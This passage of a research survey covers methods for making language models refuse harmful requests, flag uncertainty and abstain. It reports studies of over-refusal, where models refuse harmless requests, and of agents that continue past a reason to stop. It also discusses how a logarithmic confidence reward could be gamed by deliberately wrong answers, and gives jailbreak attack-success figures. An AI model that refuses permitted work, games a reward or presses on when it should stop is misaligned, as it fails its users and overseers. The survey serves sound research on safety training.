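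A check on the request alone might miss a harmful meaning that appears in plain words only after the model decodes the request. In OpenAI's example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code. The model decodes it in its chain of thought, finds that the user wants to take payments that the police can't trace, compares this with the policy and refuses.

OpenAI reported that its o1 model refused more harmful requests than GPT-4o and rival models, and fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ri and colleagues didn't find both improvements together in open models. But o1 differed from the models it was compared with in much more than its safety training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the policy reasoning contributed.

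In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) later tried to pass this skill on to six small models by fine-tuning them on reasoning that larger models had written while referring to a policy. The small models learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning that looked sensible. Using a larger or safer teacher model did not reliably make the small model safer.

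Pathmanathan and Huang trace the remaining unsafe answers to the student's original model. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal state at the end was closer to the original model's. A model can apparently learn to reason well about policy and still keep some of its earlier unsafe behavior. To filter out unsafe answers, they sampled eight responses and kept the one least like the original model by this measure. The filter cut successful attacks by 28–35% on three benchmarks and still worked after reinforcement learning, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by 8% and 11%.

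### Rewarding the result of the reasoning

Imitation may be part of the problem. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) uses only a light round of imitation before reinforcement learning. Its method, TARS, gives the model a mix of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests. The model writes eight responses to each, and training makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

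The reward depends on whether the request is harmful. For harmful requests, a moderation system rates how harmful the answer is in several categories. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that rating. For harmless and ambiguous requests, a separate model rates how helpful the answer is. Any response without a properly marked chain of thought gets a reward of zero.

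Kim, Tajwar and colleagues found that it was essential to train on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. When they used harmful requests alone, the reward soon reached its ceiling and the responses became very short, because a bare refusal always scored well and reasoning added nothing. With harmless requests included, the model had to work out whether each request was harmful. The trained model wrote about 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and about 457 on requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional, where the right answer is less obvious.

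This study also has one of the cleaner tests of whether reasoning itself helps. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained a second model with the same prompts and rewards but no chain of thought, and it struck a worse balance between safety and needless refusals than the first. A third model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning without reinforcement learning, did worse than the one that didn't reason. All three started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

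### Marking each step

A model can also flag risk during a long chain of thought. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to end each step of its reasoning with one of three markers, for safe, unsafe or think again. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the reasoning for the training data, and a guardrail labelled each step. The software hides from the user any steps and answers marked unsafe.

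Besides the usual cross-entropy, Zhu and colleagues added a loss that compares the correct marker with its opposite. If the model gives the correct one probability *a* and the opposite one probability *b*, the loss is

−log σ(log *a* − log *b*) = −log( *a* / (*a* + *b*) ),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. If a step is unsafe and the model gives "unsafe" 0.2 and "safe" 0.6, the loss is 1.39. With the probabilities reversed it is 0.29. Only the ratio matters, so this term concentrates on the mistake that would do the most damage.

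Zhu and colleagues measured what each part added. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with handwritten prompts meant to get round a model's safety training.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 46% | 66% | 92% |
| Reasoning without markers | 8% | 12% | 52% | 82% |
| Reasoning with markers | 4% | 7% | 36% | 49% |
| Markers and the extra loss | 0% | 4% | 17% | 37% |

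For Qwen and Llama, learning to reason accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Mistral and Vicuna gained little from reasoning alone and much more from the markers. One likely reason the markers help is that each becomes part of the prefix, so the model writes its next step after a plain statement that the last one was unsafe. Attack success doesn't measure how accurate the markers are or how many steps pass before the first correct warning.

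The method did badly when Chen and colleagues applied it to models that already reasoned, whereas Zhu and colleagues had started from models that didn't. On DeepSeek's 7B model, the WildJailbreak figure barely changed, ending at 65.0%, and the AIME score fell from 50.0% to 30.7%. The model also refused 38% of the ordinary Alpaca requests, although Zhu and colleagues had taken their harmless training examples from Alpaca. Chen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but they used the published code.

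### When a reminder works

A direct comparison of the three places would use the same check in each. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, where software inserts a prewritten safety reminder while the model writes, without any training. They had noticed that responses that ended safely often included a point where the model assessed whether the request was acceptable, while unsafe responses almost never did.

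Their method, SafeRemind, chooses the moment by entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about its next token:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

summed over all possible tokens. If the model is torn evenly between two tokens, *H* is 0.69. If it gives one of them 90%, *H* is 0.33. The software checks at the end of each line of reasoning and inserts a reminder when *H* is below 0.5, by default only once. It may seem odd to step in when the model is confident. But the models' own safety questions tended to come at such moments, and Kim, Jin and colleagues take low entropy as a sign that the model is settling on a course. The evidence for that reading is thin, since the average entropy before a safety question was 1.30, against 1.45 to 1.55 before other kinds of text.

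The table compares positions on DeepSeek's 7B model. The first column of figures is the share of responses to harmful requests that a guardrail judged safe.

| Position of the reminder | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 86% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 99% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
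| In the reasoning, at low entropy | 90% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Putting the reminder in the prompt gave the worst results on almost every measure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work with a similar result, which may arise because a model attends more to its own text than to the prompt while reasoning. These results are evidence against reminding the model early, but not against PreSafe, which changes the model's weights and adds no text.

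A reminder after the reasoning did surprisingly well, producing almost as many safe responses as one placed in the reasoning every time, and fewer needless refusals, though the model then also refused 9.2% of the mathematics problems. When Kim, Jin and colleagues allowed up to four low-entropy reminders, safe responses rose to 97% and refusals of harmless requests to 24.4%, about the same balance as with a reminder in the answer. Good timing seems to help mainly with the mathematics score, because the software interrupts less often.

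When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, only 68% of responses were safe, compared with 90% for the fixed sentences. Its reminders were often vague, apparently because the harmful request influenced what it wrote. A model that has to write its own warning could have the same problem, which is a reason to train it on a fixed phrase or token instead.

SafeRemind did less well in tests by Ri and colleagues. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered compliance with their harder harmful prompts only from 86.9% to 80.8%. On Phi-4-Reasoning, compliance fell from 47.3% to 33.3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 38.5% to 70.4%.

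### InvThink: listing the harms before the answer

*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to list the possible harms of its answer, explain the consequences of each, and set constraints that the answer must meet, all before writing it. For the sleeping tablets, the model might list a dangerous combination with the prescribed sedative, note that the two together can slow breathing, and rule out recommending any tablet before a pharmacist has checked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the training examples, which list an average of 2.4 harms per request.

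The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the answer. A moderation system scores the answer's risk in each category, and the reward is 1 minus the highest score. Suppose four responses to the same request have risk scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.85. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15, with an average of 0.65. Training makes the two responses above the average more likely and the two below it less likely. This applies to every token, including the list of harms, so lists that lead to safe answers become more common, whether or not they are true or complete. A refusal earns nearly the full reward.

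The main test uses harmful requests about finance, law and medicine. Three judge models rate each response from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the averages for Qwen-3-8B:

| Method | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.12 |
| Prompt with a general safety instruction | 2.39 |
| Prompt to list harms first | 2.02 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.62 |
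| InvThink fine-tuning | 1.58 |
| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.22 |

InvThink improves greatly on the untrained model, but the fairer comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, which achieves about four fifths of the same reduction without any list of harms. The remaining gap (1.22 for InvThink against 1.62) is still worthwhile, and InvThink also did better on two other models. But its training examples contained Gemini's reasoning and new answers as well as the lists, so some of the gap may come from better examples rather than from listing harms.

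Kim, Kim and colleagues tested whether listing harms makes a model safer. They rewrote 23,063 training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, keeping the length and structure the same, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each version. The two models were equally safe. Harmfulness was 1.23 for the version that listed harms and 1.01 for the one that listed goals, and neither answered any of the harmful StrongReject requests. They conclude that thinking about harms makes no difference at the fine-tuning stage, and credit reinforcement learning with the better balance between safety and helpfulness.

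The experiment is less decisive than that, because both models also refused 98% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. Models that refuse nearly everything can't differ much in safety, regardless of what they learned to list. A model trained with the full method, which includes reinforcement learning, refused 36% of the same harmless requests, or 32% with a penalty for needless refusals, but those results came from a different base model. Nobody has yet trained both versions with reinforcement learning, which could reveal a difference.

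### Deciding first or thinking first

The argument for judging the request first is that later reasoning can't reverse a refusal the model has already given. A chain of thought gives an attacker more to manipulate. One attack on TARS, by someone with full access to the model, kept it from finishing its reasoning properly in 31% of responses, though most of these were still safe. Kim, Kim and colleagues identify attacks that supply a false list of harms as an open question for InvThink. Deciding before reasoning avoids attacks on the reasoning, but the model then has to decide from the request alone.

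Ri and colleagues found that open models have already largely decided whether to refuse before they start reasoning. A linear probe on the model's state at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself predicted almost nothing. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after a fifth of its length and sampled eight answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed. At most a third of the chains of thought ever switched between leaning towards refusal and compliance, and 71–92% of those switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

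These results suggest that a model isn't necessarily weighing up a request just because its reasoning reads that way. They don't show that deciding early is wise, because the probe predicts what the model will do, and the model may be wrong. The outcome also isn't always fixed, since Pathmanathan and Huang's student models often gave safe answers on other attempts at requests where a first attempt had failed. The few swings in reasoning that mattered nearly always moved the answer toward the new argument, so reasoning can sometimes change the outcome.

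Most attempts to strengthen the judgment's influence on the answer have mainly produced more refusals. Ri and colleagues retested six training methods, including R1-ACT, which adds an explicit assessment of harm to the reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, R1-ACT cut compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 57.0% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 37.8%. On the other three models, it raised both rates. They did not test PreSafe, TARS, InvThink or Reasoning-to-Defend.

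The best evidence for thinking first is the TARS comparison, where the same rewards worked better with reasoning than without. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues also compared the models' activations before the reasoning began, and found that attack prompts and harmless ones lay further apart in the model trained to reason. They measured this on a two-dimensional map, which can distort distances. If the result holds up, training a model to reason also improves its judgment of a request before it reasons. A developer could then refuse at once when an early risk score is very high, and leave other requests to a check during or after the reasoning.

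For requests that are harmful on their face, deciding early seems better because it takes little compute and PreSafe's results on DeepSeek's models are strong. An early decision can't help the son with the sleeping tablets, because his question should get an answer. Only a later check might help him, and only if the model knows that the two drugs are dangerous together. The safety tests in these studies use harmful requests, with harmless ones added to count needless refusals. To test whether a list of harms prevents dangerous mistakes, someone would have to ask a model ordinary medical questions with and without the list, and have a pharmacist read the answers.

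## Can a model tell in advance that it does not know?

The son who asked about sleeping tablets needs a warning that the model doesn't know whether the two drugs are safe together. A user who might get false technical advice, such as a faulty command for restoring a hospital's database, needs the same kind of warning.

Models seldom flag uncertainty unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedging only weakly separated wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. Of 471 answers to questions with a missing detail, only 27 mentioned the gap or stated an assumption first.

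### Early training on "I know" and "I don't know"

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The model estimates P(IK) before proposing an answer, unlike P(True), which it estimates for an existing answer. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of question but less well calibrated on new ones.

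R-Tuning (2024) trained models to act on such a judgment. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, in which developers put the training questions to the model, mark the ones beyond its knowledge as "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. Collecting these labels takes considerable resources, and they are accurate only for the version of the model that answered the questions. If a later version has learned an answer, training on the old label still teaches it to abstain.

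### A token for "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) did not need question-and-answer labels. They added an IDK token to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text, where the next word serves as the correct answer. Whenever the model's most probable next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to the IDK token.

Let *g* be the probability that the model gives the correct token, and *m* the highest probability it gives any token. The share of the target that moves is

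λ = ½ · (1 − *g*/*m*),

and the loss is

−(1 − λ) log p(correct token) − λ log p(IDK).

After "The antidote to paracetamol poisoning is", a model might give "naloxone", an antidote to opioids, a higher probability than the correct word, "acetylcysteine". If each drug name is one token, the invented probabilities below give λ = ½ · (1 − 0.20/0.50) = 0.30. Cross-entropy training changes each token's score in proportion to its target probability minus its current probability.

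| Next token | Probability now | Target | Change in score (proportional to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acetylcysteine" | 0.200 | 0.70 | +0.500 |
| "naloxone" | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
| IDK | 0.001 | 0.30 | +0.299 |
| All others together | 0.299 | 0 | −0.299 |

The step teaches the model both to give the right answer and to express some uncertainty. When the model's top prediction is already correct, λ is zero, and an extra term, −log(1 − p(IDK)), lowers the probability of the IDK token.

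λ, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top choice, not how unsure the model is. If the model gives "naloxone" a probability of 0.95 and the correct drug 0.01, λ is 0.49. If the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.20, λ is only 0.10. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest shifts, and these are the mistakes that most need a warning.

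The factor of ½ caps the IDK token's share of the target probability, so the correct token always keeps at least half. The IDK token can still be the most likely prediction, because the correct word differs from one unfamiliar question to the next while the IDK token stays the same. Without the cap and the extra term, the models learned to put most of their probability on IDK everywhere. Even with both, training broke down on the two smallest models.

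Cohen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on short factual completions. They report the share of attempted answers that were right and the share of all questions answered correctly, which together give these counts per 1,000 questions:

| Method | PopQA: right / wrong / no answer | TriviaQA: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 355 / 645 / 0 | 520 / 480 / 0 |
| Threshold on the first token's probability | 206 / 113 / 681 | 411 / 173 / 416 |
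| Semantic entropy | 204 / 93 / 703 | 525 / 241 / 234 |
| IDK tuning | 205 / 57 / 738 | 520 / 197 / 283 |

Semantic entropy methods sample several answers and measure how much they differ in meaning. In this version, the model answered only if more than half of its samples agreed.

On PopQA, IDK tuning removed about 590 errors per thousand questions and lost 150 correct answers. On TriviaQA it lost none, but more errors remained. A simple threshold, which needs no training, achieved most of the reduction in errors on PopQA. IDK tuning then halved the remaining errors without losing more correct answers.

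The IDK token replaces the first wrong token, so the warning appears where the error would have started. This timing suits a one-word answer better than a page of advice. When Cohen and colleagues had the model write summaries, they ignored the IDK token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a longer text.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

A model that leaves 738 of 1,000 questions unanswered would score badly on most leaderboards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that penalizing unanswered questions is a main reason why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Some errors are to be expected after pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn from the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained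 should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage that.

Those tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and abstaining scores nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining.

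Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points and abstaining still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75. At 60% confidence, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

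IDK tuning lowers Mistral's score on 1,000 PopQA questions from 355 to 205 under ordinary grading, but raises it from −1,580 to about +30 when each wrong answer loses 3 points.

Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in each question, so that it is clear when a guess is acceptable. They concede that the penalty for an error would ideally reflect the real harm it causes, but this is impractical because the harm varies too much between uses. A developer of a medical product could still choose a severe penalty, such as 9, which would require 90% confidence to answer.

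Stating the rule isn't enough for a model that hasn't learned to follow it. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) told code-writing models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know". In their printed example, the task was to test whether a number is a difference of two squares, but the model wrote a program that tested for a sum of two squares. The other models they studied also tended to write code anyway. A penalty also doesn't prevent errors that the model is sure of, so the model's confidence has to be accurate.

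### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers during training. TruthRL, a method that Zhang and colleagues examine, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. By Kalai and colleagues' rule, answering is then worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to state a probability instead, with a method called RLCR. After reasoning, the model gives an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward as

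*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score of a single prediction. Suppose the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gets the highest average reward when its stated confidence *q* equals its chance *p* of being right. The average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². Its derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so it is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². That grows with *p*, so the model also gains by finding better answers.

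A logarithmic penalty would also reward accurate confidence, but a model could exploit it. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31, while a model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0. The Brier score removes this incentive because an honest model with probability *p* of being right averages *p*², which is never negative.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR greatly improved calibration while accuracy stayed high, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. The model states its confidence after its reasoning, so this saves no computing time, but software can read the confidence before the user sees the answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to confidence stated during the reasoning, which could allow an earlier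 warning.

### Better answers or better abstaining?

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors simply because it answers fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about, so they compared methods at the same answer rate.

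Zhang and colleagues compared abstention training with selective answering, in which the model answers every question and software withholds the answers with low confidence scores. They divided the difference in errors between the two methods into two parts, the number of withheld answers that were wrong and the number of additional questions the trained model got right.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to withhold 30 answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an average of 59% of withheld answers were wrong when the software chose them by plain probability. That would leave 22 errors among the 70 answers given. With semantic entropy the figure was 85%, which would leave about 15 errors. TruthRL's figure was 84%, no better than semantic entropy, so its remaining advantage came from its training, which also corrected a net 5% of the answers given and would bring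 the errors down to about 11.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and let a probe decide which answers to withhold. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, the error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The margin over TruthRL is small, and TruthRL did as well or better in 10 of 27 comparisons. The probe's practical advantage is that an operator can adjust its threshold, for instance so that the model answers freely in a quiz game and cautiously on a hospital's website. TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Several newer methods, including *TIAR* (2026), try to address this problem by adjusting the credit for abstaining during training.

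The probe has two drawbacks. It evaluates an answer the model has already written, and it needs refitting after each round of training. This training often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Sometimes a question leaves out information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. The benchmark contains 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises and ones whose answer nobody knows.

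Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, the rate of correct abstention fell almost to zero. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. They often made up a fact missing from the question and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in the chain of thought.

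The newest scores, which cover part of the benchmark, show that this habit can change quickly. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on a single question, which asks the price of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth.

Their training uses two copies of the model, a teacher that never changes and a student. Both receive the question, but only the teacher receives a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The student generates 32 answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at every token. Ten such updates make the student behave as though the instruction were in its prompt. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 744 test questions, more than half of them from AbstentionBench.

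| Qwen3-4B | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Correct answers to answerable questions | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone question | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

On the AbstentionBench questions alone, the share the model handled correctly rose from 63.0% to 83.3%. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone question and trained on that version, the model abstained no more than before. Two other questions, both complicated puzzles, brought almost no improvement. On the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), the payphone question worked less well than the plain instruction.

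One question can be enough because the model has already detected that information is missing. Before training, when Qwen3-4B's chain of thought stated that a fact was missing, the model still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Training cut that rate almost tenfold. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but don't say so. This kind of training would probably help less with the sedative question, because a false belief about two drugs doesn't leave the question visibly incomplete the way a missing dose or weight does.

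Stronger models still carry on when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested models as agents on tasks where the reason to stop appears only during the work. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.4% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 67.7% and Kimi K2.5 in 48.5%. The most common failure for every model was to come across the reason to stop and continue anyway, as GPT-5.5 did in 28.1% of runs. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested six models on instructions for robots, the best abstained only 39.0% of the time, and more reasoning made GPT-5.4 family models abstain less. When a request is incomplete, the best reply is often to ask for the missing fact.

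### Forecasting an error before the first word

Earlier work on harmful output showed that probes can predict a failure from the model's internal state. Most probes for factual errors have been trained on one answer per question, labeled right or wrong. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) instead samples ten answers per question and uses the fraction that are wrong as the label. If a model's most probable answer is right but four of its ten samples are wrong, the old label is 0 and the new one is 0.4. The new label is the future-risk score measured before the first token, with error in place of harm.

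Their probe also learns how much weight to give each token of the question, then classifies the weighted average of the tokens' activations. The simpler linear probe weights all tokens equally. The table shows the average AUROC over five models with up to 9 billion parameters.

| | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before writing* | | | |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
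| Linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, right/wrong labels | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, fraction wrong | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| *After writing* | | | |
| Attention probe, fraction wrong | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The fraction helped by only two or three points on average. Learning where to look in the question helped more. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the probe did as well before the model answered as after. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, the probe did clearly better after the model answered.

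A strict threshold may explain why Ashok and May, in apparent conflict with these results, couldn't predict wrong multiple-choice answers before the model wrote them. They counted a forecast only if it was right at least 90% of the time. A probe with an AUROC of 0.73 ranks questions usefully but may almost never make forecasts that reliable. Its scores can be used to choose which medical questions need a literature search, but they don't establish that the rest are safe.

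Labelling ten samples per question requires a correct answer to compare them with. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) describe a method that does not need one in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They estimate uncertainty from the raw token scores in the first part of a response, and stop the model once further tokens no longer change the estimate. They then train a small network to predict that estimate from the question alone. In tests that included questions about patients' medical records, part of a response was often enough for a useful estimate. But the network learns to reproduce the model's own uncertainty. If the model is consistently confident in a false claim that two drugs are safe together, a probe can learn to flag the error only from a target based on the correct answer.

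### Early signals in code

A program can be wrong even when every line looks familiar. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured how well standard signals of uncertainty predicted whether a program would fail its tests. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of programming tasks. Six signals, such as the entropy of the first token, were available before the model wrote any code. Another 17 used the program itself, the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or several alternative programs.

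Before the model wrote any code, the best AUROC was 0.70, for one model on one set of tasks, and most settings fell between 0.52 and 0.62. Measuring after the model had written the code hardly helped. The best of the 17 signals reached between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the model and the tasks, and no signal was best everywhere. Any comparison with the results on factual questions should take into account that these signals are formulas applied to the model's output, and that nobody had trained them to find errors.

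The weakness is that token probabilities measure how natural a continuation is, not whether the program is correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang show a program that should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighbours. Each token follows naturally from the last, so the model's confidence is about as high as for a correct program. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of tasks, programs with high confidence could even be less likely to pass than the rest. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of these tasks, but none of its programs in the top tenth by confidence passed.

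Rescaling the confidence scores made them look much better without making them more informative. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, it cut the Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061, but predicting a 6.5% chance of success for every program would have scored the same.

### When acting on the flag makes things worse

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, tested what happens when software acts on such a signal. They trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which here measures how much several programs for the same task differ in behaviour. The model first wrote its most probable program. If the probe's score was above a threshold, the model sampled new programs until one scored below the threshold or it reached the limit of five attempts. In a second version, the model kept trying until a program passed its tests.

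The table gives the number of working programs, out of 31 tasks from HumanEval and 155 from BigCodeBench.

| Model | HumanEval: first program / probe / tests | BigCodeBench: first program / probe / tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 / 9 / 14 | 42 / 37 / 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 25 / 24 / 27 | 46 / 40 / 58 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 19 / 18 / 27 | 28 / 37 / 59 |

Rewriting whenever the probe signalled uncertainty lowered the number of working programs in five of the six set-ups. The losses were small, two of them only one task each, and the total across all six set-ups fell from 172 to 165. This is weak evidence that the method does harm in general, but good evidence that it doesn't reliably help. It also took more than four times as long on HumanEval.

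Acting earlier worked no better. Rakasi and colleagues also read a probe before the model generated its first token and, when the probe indicated uncertainty, switched the model to a more careful way of choosing tokens. Accuracy fell in four of six set-ups.

Rewriting flagged answers can reduce the number of correct ones even if the flag is informative. Suppose a model writes 50 programs and the probe flags 20 of them. 27 of the 30 unflagged programs work, compared with 12 of the 20 flagged ones, so the flag finds the riskier programs. But the flagged tasks are also harder, and a randomly sampled replacement is often worse than the model's first choice. If half of the replacements work, rewriting all 20 flagged programs leaves 10 of them working instead of 12. In general, replacing *k* flagged answers changes the number of correct ones by *k*(*b* − *a*), where *a* is the share of flagged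 answers that were right and *b* is the share of replacements that are right.

Using tests avoids the problem because only programs that fail get replaced. It improved every set-up, by 2 to 8 tasks on HumanEval and 12 to 31 on BigCodeBench. Part of that gain is artificial, though, because the tests that decided when to stop seem to have also scored the result, so a model got credit if any of its five attempts passed. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using uncertainty signals, which take little compute, to decide when to run compute-intensive tests.

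A flag is therefore only as useful as the response to it. If each failure among the same 20 flagged programs loses 3 points, releasing them all scores 12 − 24 = −12, rewriting them scores 10 − 30 = −20, and withholding them scores 0. Under ordinary grading, withholding is the worst option, scoring 0 against 12 for releasing and 10 for rewriting. For the sedative question, a second answer from the same model would probably repeat the mistake. Sending the son to a pharmacist would prevent it, and would be only a small inconvenience if the first answer had been right.

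## When should a model ask, confirm or quit?

If the model asks the son which sedative his mother takes, he can answer in a few seconds and might not need to call a pharmacist. But a model could find something to ask about in almost any request, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

### Weighing a question against its cost

A model should ask a question when the answer would reduce expected harm by more than the question bothers the user. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of giving harmful advice about the tablets, and knowing the name of the sedative would cut this to 2%. If harmful advice counts as 50 units and the bother of a question as 1, asking avoids (0.10 − 0.02) × 50 = 4 units of expected harm, so the model should ask. Also asking about the mother's weight might cut the risk from 2% to 1%. That would avoid only 0.5 units, so the model should answer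 without asking. The second question would be worth asking only if harmful advice counted as more than 100 units.

*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule for a model that is unsure what the user wants or what condition a patient has. For a question *q* that costs *c*,

net value of *q* = E[ best expected utility after the answer ] − best expected utility now − *c*,

where the average runs over the answers the user might give. The model asks the question with the highest net value and stops asking when no question has a positive one. Under this rule, a question has value only if some answer would change what the model does. The son could say a great deal about his mother's evenings, but if the model would send him to the pharmacist in any case, it has no reason to ask.

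The burden of asking is harder to measure. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases it on message length, with no penalty up to 100 words from the model and 50 from the user. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. The burden also depends on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that work on several tasks for one person. An agent that looks up a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with other tasks, but an agent that asks can work on something else while it waits. Timing matters too, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments in which people's performance on a task depended on when someone interrupted them.

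The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its own risk. If the model wrongly classifies the two drugs as safe together, it may estimate a 1% chance of harm. By that estimate, asking could prevent at most 0.5 units of harm, so the model won't ask.

### Why assistants learned to answer at once

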